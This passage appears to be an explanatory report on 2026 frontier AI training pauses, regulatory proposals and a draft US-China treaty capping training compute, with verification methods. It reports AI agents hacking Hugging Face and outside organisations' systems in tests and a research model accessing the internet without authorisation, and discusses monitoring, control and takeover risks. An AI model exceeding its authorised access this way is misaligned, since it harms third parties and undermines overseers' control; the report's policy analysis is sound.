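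Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards success at tasks.

### OpenAI's stops

OpenAI began the August pause because its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability defined as "critical" in the company's safety rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also suspended its researchers' use of frontier models for work that involved running code or reaching the internet, then allowed individual jobs to resume after review.

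The two-week pause had ended before the public heard of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported on 18 August that training had already resumed under tighter controls, although much of the work on Astra remained on hold. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August.

The September pause was broader and followed a research model's unauthorised access to the internet. It ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

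OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision did not prevent OpenAI from training other models.

### Anthropic's stops

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause applied only to certain training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks.

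Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, pretraining researchers took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Moving researchers may slow a company for longer than pausing training, because their projects stop until they return.

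On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, meaning the match between the model's behaviour and its developers' intentions, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the improvements are not good enough in January, the company will wait longer. Amodei acknowledged that the smaller-scale research still under way would make up for part of the delay.

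### How fast a stop can be, and who can check it

If OpenAI's new monitoring rules work as planned, a suspicious run would stop in about an hour. Automated monitors examine a model's activity and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff suspect a serious security breach and cannot rule it out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

Outsiders have much more trouble confirming that a run has stopped. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the delay, and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. There is some independent reason to believe the delay happened, because Anthropic mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But outsiders can't tell from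 the prospectus when pretraining starts.

Independent evaluators could provide better evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

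### Did the pauses slow AI down?

The pauses have had no measurable effect on the pace of new models so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These dates don't prove that the pauses had no effect, because companies often finish training a model long before they release it. A delay to a training run in August might not affect releases until 2027.

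Even then, the effect would be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year, so six weeks of progress is about 0.06 units, less than a sixteenth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody knows exactly when the next model would have appeared without the pause, and an ordinary engineering problem could easily delay a model by six weeks.

A training run that starts late may also finish with a shorter delay, because the company's compute grows in the meantime. Suppose a company's compute quadruples every year and it planned a 100-day run. If it starts six weeks late, it will have about 17% more compute. If it uses all of the extra compute for the run, training will take about 85 days and end 27 days late instead of 42.

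The new safeguards may have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers, so the same chips do about 17% less of that work. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls this a substantial tax on compute but notes that it does not apply to all of OpenAI's internal inference. If OpenAI's compute grows at the industry's rate of 2.5-fold a year, that growth will make up the difference in about ten weeks.

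Anthropic's longest known delay of the year was in releasing a model. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Such a delay need not slow research, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build its successor.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei (2026) wants a much longer delay than any company has yet made. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He said he had changed his mind about the pace of progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more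 capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers could use the extra time to study it. This is a good argument for waiting until there is something to study, but a weaker one against the original proposal for a six-month pause, since governments could have used that time to prepare rules and inspections.

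The September essay set out three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes both commitments but finds that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

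In November Amodei turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely and that its benefits will be great. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it.
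- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A waiting period would limit how soon a powerful new model could help to build its successors.
- Models above certain levels of ability would have to meet matching safety standards.

The proposal would slow AI development by imposing a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

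The length of the wait is not the length of the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. The time lost depends on how much the new model would have sped them up:

delay = waiting period × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, a 90-day wait delays research by 15 days. If it doubles the speed of research, the same wait delays it by 45 days. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two days in the first case and seven in the second. The rule would therefore slow progress only slightly while new models help only a little, and most when AI is greatly speeding up its own development.

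Enforcement would depend on distinguishing safety research from work that makes models more capable. Anthropic makes that distinction itself under its voluntary rule. Tech Trenches regards this as a serious weakness, since some research improves both safety and capability.

### OpenAI's cap on superintelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They argued that even a system that tried to do what people wanted could escape human control if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people's own abilities grew.

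Under OpenAI's proposal, which contains no numbers, developers would agree on a series of thresholds and prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. To cross the first, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor what a model was doing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

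OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested earlier in November, and on other tests. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's prediction of the next text fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely fragments. The score depends on how a developer divides the text, so an equally good model would score 16 if the fragments were twice as long. Pachocki has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently.

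Scoring every model per character on the same text would solve that problem. But perplexity mainly measures what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and longer inference can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its perplexity, so the other tests would have to detect those gains.

### Limiting the compute used for research

Amodei's fifth principle could instead take the form of a limit on the compute that companies devote to making models more capable. He prefers safety standards tied to ability, but Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how a compute limit might operate. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. Their proposal starts with regular, audited reports:

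1. Each company logs every job on its chips, recording details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.
3. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs. Any job that helps to make models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
4. The company estimates how much of its compute is idle.
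5. It publishes the share devoted to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

Companies would then limit capabilities research to 15% of their compute. They could use the rest to serve customers, look for misuse or do safety research. In the proposal's example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After it cuts capabilities research to roughly 20%, it uses 51% to serve customers.

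Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly, by about a year. They stress that they are not very confident in the details and that a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up stronger, longer-lasting controls.

A rough check supports a delay of about that length in the growth of compute for capabilities research. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of its former research compute. But 15% of a growing total is also a growing amount. The time it takes to return to the starting level is:

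delay in years = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Yearly growth of the company's compute | Starting share 64% | Starting share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 19 months | 16 months |
| 3.3-fold | 15 months | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 13 months | 10 months |

The 50% column is closer to OpenAI's position in 2025, when about half its compute went to research. Some of that research concerned safety, so the starting share that applies here would have been lower.

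The delay in new abilities could be shorter than the delay in compute. Researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, so losing three-quarters of their compute would reduce their progress by less than three-quarters. Serving more customers would also bring in more money for chips, and faster growth would shorten the delay. But a shortage of compute for experiments could slow the search for better methods, which would lengthen the delay.

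A cap on the share of compute would also allow very large training runs. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 15% of that is 255,000. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 255,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice what xAI used to train Grok 4. OpenAI would have no compute left for experiments during such a run.

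Classification would probably cause the most disputes. A company could describe useful experiments as safety work or learn from its customers' conversations with its models. Larsen and Dean count customer traffic that feeds into training towards the cap, and they admit many other cases are hard to classify. Even without a cap, audited reports would let competitors check whether a company that claimed to have slowed down had done so.

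### Rivals and the case for common rules

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

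Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the day the company announced the delay, but the cost of the delay is hard to judge from this. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the decision.

The pauses also affected only part of the world's hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18 to 24% of the world's working chips. Even if both had stopped all their work, at least three-quarters of those chips would have been outside their control.

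A binding rule for all leading developers would remove most of the advantage of continuing while others paused. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that all companies comply. Coordination without government support might also be illegal, since competition law restricts agreements among rivals to limit output.

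Critics of Amodei's proposal suspect him of trying to shape the rules in Anthropic's favour. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that established laboratories would write rules that only they could afford to follow, and that Amodei does not explain how to control the regulator. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is public. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not affect small firms unless those firms later tried to compete with the leaders.

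Others think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves China out, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country.

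An American law would not by itself slow Chinese developers, whose models are only months behind. Amodei would keep the export controls while seeking talks with Beijing, and Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei does. A delay of a few weeks would use up little of the American lead, but a year's delay would exceed most current estimates of it, although it would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new American models to distil.

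## A treaty that caps the size of training runs

An agreement between the United States and China could remove the main weakness of company pauses and national laws: rivals keep developing AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted such a treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with notes on the arms-control agreements they borrowed from. They want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using the AI systems that existed when the treaty took effect.

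Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft treaty therefore makes the two countries the first members of an Executive Council and expects them to bring in other states. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it.

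### What the draft would prohibit

Article IV prohibits any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The draft also prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models have published weights, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could try to prevent large improvements.

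The upper limit is far below current practice. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute, and DeepSeek-V3 about three times. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number because better methods will make models of any given size more capable. Arms control treaties have also set caps below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the leading navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

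A developer that wanted to train a model between the two limits would have to submit all its code and data beforehand. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could later ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Each country could therefore veto the other's medium-sized projects, including commercial ones, and disputes would go to a council where both also have a veto.

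The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. The definition of training includes reinforcement learning and other later adjustments to a model, but not prompting. Developers could therefore still get better results from old models through better prompts or longer inference.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

Governments already use training compute as a legal trigger, but so far only to impose duties.

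| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties to test, reduce risks and report |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | 10^25 FLOP | A pause |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties to publish information and report incidents |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The threshold itself does not prevent the developer from finishing the training run or selling the model.

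The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives and S. 5493 in the Senate, would pause systems at or above the same threshold. That would prohibit training another model with as much compute as Grok 4, but a developer could still train one like DeepSeek's V4, which stayed just below the threshold. MIRI's limit is about a ninth of the compute used to train V4.

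### Why the limit on clusters is so low

A cap on total FLOP works only if inspectors can monitor every group of chips large enough to break it. Article V therefore requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a utilisation of 50%, 16 of them perform:

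16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second

Reaching 10^24 FLOP at that speed takes about 126 million seconds, or four years. The table gives the times for other clusters and runs.

| H100s in the cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years | about 2,000 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | 6 years | 320 years |
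| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days | 23 days | 3 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years rather than four, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Using that assumption would halve every time in the table. If the treaty allowed undeclared groups of 1,000 chips, their owners could complete a prohibited run in less than a month.

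Better training methods would weaken even the limit of 16 chips. In one year, 16 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/2,000 of what xAI used for Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, then in about seven years such a cluster could match Grok 4 with a year of training. If it fell tenfold each year, the cluster could do so in a little over three years. The technical body could respond by lowering the limit, for instance to eight chips, though this would require more inspections.

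The draft also counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together on a task. This would cover projects that train a model over the internet, if inspectors discovered that the participants were cooperating.

### Finding the chips

Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Domestic authorities would first collect compulsory declarations, then check them against sales records, electricity use, and interviews with people who build and repair data centres. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Small clusters would have to move into monitored buildings, but their owners could still use them remotely.

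An appendix to the draft sets a slower timetable. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take two years, so the drafters seem to doubt that every country could meet the 120-day deadline.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into preventing misuse at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the limit fell. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss a smaller one. Records can help trace chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. The remaining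 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners, so hundreds of thousands of chips or more could be untraceable.

New chips are easier to control. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that these controls will remain effective for longer than the search for hidden clusters, because a secret chip factory would be much larger than a secret group of chips. If the controls held, hidden clusters would be most dangerous in the first few years. After that, their chips would begin to fail and would be hard to replace.

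Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The draft suggests copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Checking what declared chips do

A declared data centre would be allowed to run existing models but not to train a large new one, so inspectors would need to tell which it was doing. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this. *How to Catch a GPU* found up to a hundred measures in one catalogue by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

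*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the main verification methods into six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Independence makes cheating harder because a violator would have to defeat each layer separately. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight.

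| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellite images and electricity data | The location of large groups of chips | Usable now |
| Inspectors on site | Whether anyone adds, moves or rewires chips | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden projects and false declarations | Usable now |
| Sensors on power supplies and network cables | Whether the work resembles training | Needs development and testing |
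| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | Needs development and testing |
| Security features in chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | About two to five years away |

Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work on chips they trusted and compare the results. If an operator divided its records into 1,000 parts and falsified 50 of them, inspectors who repeated 60 parts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If the declared work also accounted for all the chips' time, the operator would have no capacity left for a secret run. Inspectors would have to allow for small rounding differences between chips, which a dishonest operator might try to exploit.

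*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proofs that would show a training run followed the rules while keeping its details secret. The objection applies to any treaty that relies on remote checks. The MIRI draft instead starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access. If even they could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

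That fallback needs no new technology, but the chips it switches off can no longer serve customers. Better tools would therefore make the treaty less expensive and less intrusive. One option is to slow the links between chips so that the chips could still run models but not train them efficiently.

Military and intelligence sites are harder to monitor. The draft allows less physical access to them and relies more on automated checks, although a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it there. Barnett adds that an honest government also has to convince its rivals that it is hiding nothing at these sites.

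### Limits on research

Article VIII would ban or closely monitor research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover distributed training, the manufacture of AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient ones. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it, because better methods would keep reducing the size of the clusters that inspectors must find. A single discovery could also suddenly reduce the compute needed. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced it about sevenfold, or about two years of ordinary progress. Governments might have little warning of a similar discovery during a halt.

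Limits on chips could not prevent small-scale research into new AI methods. According to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that capacity without declaring it. However, a secret team would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster to find out which of its ideas worked at a large scale.

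Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research. Governments could begin immediately with whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees. They could model rewards for whistleblowers on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A company could have an AI system search its code for banned research and pass only suspicious findings to inspectors, but somebody would have to check that the company had shown the system all its code and had not found a way to fool it.

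Another check would examine the code of every large training run for methods that nobody knew before the treaty. This would prevent a secret team from using its discoveries at a declared data centre. The check would be useless against a team with its own secret data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the most difficult problem.

The number of people to monitor is manageable, at least for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. The remaining effort might come from governments with more money and better security than an average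 laboratory.

AI systems could undo much of this, because inspectors who track job histories and absences from conferences would not detect research done by a model. Scher thinks AI may do much or even all of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few human experts.

### Would auditors inside companies be enough?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, think that debates about verification pay too much attention to advanced technology. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have access to the buildings and permission to read code, messages and records of what the chips are doing. Companies already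 collect most of this information for their own use.

Such inspectors could enforce rules that cannot be written as a FLOP cap. They could see whether a training run was teaching a model to write code or to resist misuse. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or how much compute a company spends on having its models improve their successors. Choussat and Khoja believe this could support many years of delay while researchers develop better tools.

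Companies would object that inspectors from a rival country could steal their methods. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspections would change little because states can already obtain these methods by hacking companies or recruiting their staff. States probably can get many methods this way, but open access would let them copy more, and faster, and a government might not want to give up whatever protection its companies still have.

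The proposal is convincing for publicly known companies. For hidden projects, it relies on production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data to show that no large group of chips is missing. Those methods would probably expose a secret site with 100,000 chips but might miss one with 1,000. Inspections inside companies are therefore more suitable for a slowdown than for a halt that has to prevent every dangerous project.

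### Would the United States and China agree?

Neither government is close to accepting such a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not exist and proposed building up to a treaty in stages. The two countries could begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They could then exchange information about their data centres each year and test inspection methods before accepting any limits.

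The treaty would have different drawbacks for the United States and China. An equal cap would remove most of the advantage that the United States gets from having more chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. China would remain far behind in the capacity to run existing models, and it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and question its own researchers at the inspectors' request.

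Choussat and Khoja expect both governments to become more willing if AI causes mass unemployment or helps terrorists, since each would suffer from the other's mistakes. They and Barnett cite the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. This precedent suggests that rivals may accept such inspections once they are frightened. But they might take a long time to agree, since the nuclear powers had lived with the danger for decades before they did.

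The treaty would also hinder ordinary research and use of AI. Students and hobbyists could train models below 10^22 FLOP without permission, a limit that 16 H100s would take one to two weeks to reach. A scientist who wanted to test a new method in a larger run would first need the technical body to approve the method. The ban on more efficient chip designs would keep electricity bills high for people who only wanted to run existing models. Researchers in nearby fields might have to report job changes, submit papers before publication or work on monitored computers.

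Scher warns that, without proper safeguards, governments could use the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues answer that uncontrolled development is more dangerous to freedom, because it could give a handful of people control over the most powerful technology in the world. That argument depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon. For someone who doubts that, the treaty would mean accepting surveillance to prevent a remote danger.

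### Sabotage and force

A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If every member of the Executive Council consented, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the idea, gives the inspected country no right of refusal, but no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China rely on their own intelligence services.

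Article XII deals with a country or group that builds prohibited AI anyway. Other countries should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if time was short, they could hack the project to sabotage it, seize chips or bomb a data centre. They would have to explain the action publicly and stop when the danger was over. The article also applies to countries that never joined, though only members would have promised not to retaliate.

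Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. In their account, no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI if it could damage the rival's training runs by hacking or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Choussat and Khoja also see sabotage as a fallback if one side refuses inspections, and mention corrupting training data, damaging chips and disrupting key suppliers.

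A treaty would make such threats less dangerous by defining what counts as a violation. Without agreed limits, one government might see a large training run as ordinary business while another sees it as the start of a bid for supremacy. Sabotage is much easier against a huge, known data centre than against small, hidden ones, so it would work best against projects that inspectors could find anyway.

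The drafters cite past action against Iraq and Iran. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and in June 2025 both bombed Iranian nuclear sites. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat of one might not be believable.

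The wider record of arms control is mixed. Under the first START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons factories and verifiably destroyed most of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and then tested one. That is a considerable success by the usual standards of arms control, but Scher and colleagues set a stricter standard because they believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal.

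### When the limits would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the limits once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. A powerful country could refuse to do this, and the others would have to decide whether to use force.

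Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that arms and environmental treaties offer little guidance on when a cap should end. None of those he examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specifies when its purpose would be complete. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke considers several ways to decide when to raise a cap on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could use the wait to prepare to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might disagree with its verdict and resent the loss of control. He recommends combining the two. The limits would hold for a fixed period while a new organisation, founded at the start, worked out the conditions for safe development.

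Finke would also make it easier to leave, with only four months' notice. He chose that figure because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could respond if an outsider began building one. A shorter notice period might persuade more governments to sign, but it would offer little protection against a member that kept its chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed in earlier sections, a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents, such as Meta's Prometheus, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen this breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the chips' useful work.

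Cooperation may become harder to sustain even if nobody intends to leave the treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a pause between two rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumed development would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other would have less time to detect it and respond. In one worked example, the countries have good reason to cooperate for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

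The number of months depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason for the draft to include the power to cap chip production. If the stock of computing power stopped growing, the time available to respond would still shrink, mainly because of better methods, but more slowly.

### The closing window

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to impose such a treaty before they decide they want one. He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each of them.

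| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued improvement in methods; new approaches to AI and greater use of long inference; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release or theft of such a model; release of models that can operate and spread without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new production; advances in distributed training; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
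| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of international inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

The developments in the top row mostly involve knowledge or software, which people can copy indefinitely. Chips are easier to recover, at least in principle, and governments can change their minds about inspections. Barnett assigned the categories by judgement rather than measurement, and one development can lead to another. If states lose track of existing chips, for example, each improvement in methods becomes more dangerous, because more people have unmonitored hardware to use it on.

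He defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, including any model that would greatly speed up the development of a dangerous successor, even if it could not cause a disaster itself. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have that ability, and they designed their treaty to control training while leaving inference mostly free. The assumption that models lack this ability is less secure now that Anthropic says its own models write most of its new code.

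If such a model already existed, the limit of 16 chips would be too high, because an undeclared cluster of that size could probably run it. Governments would then need to monitor how people used even small clusters, or allow those clusters to run only approved models.

Barnett does not claim to know when the window will close, because nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many or predict a model's capabilities before training. He concludes from this uncertainty that governments should act early. A sceptic could reply that the same uncertainty would justify almost any restriction at almost any time, so the argument is strongest for measures that impose little burden and leave the larger decision open.

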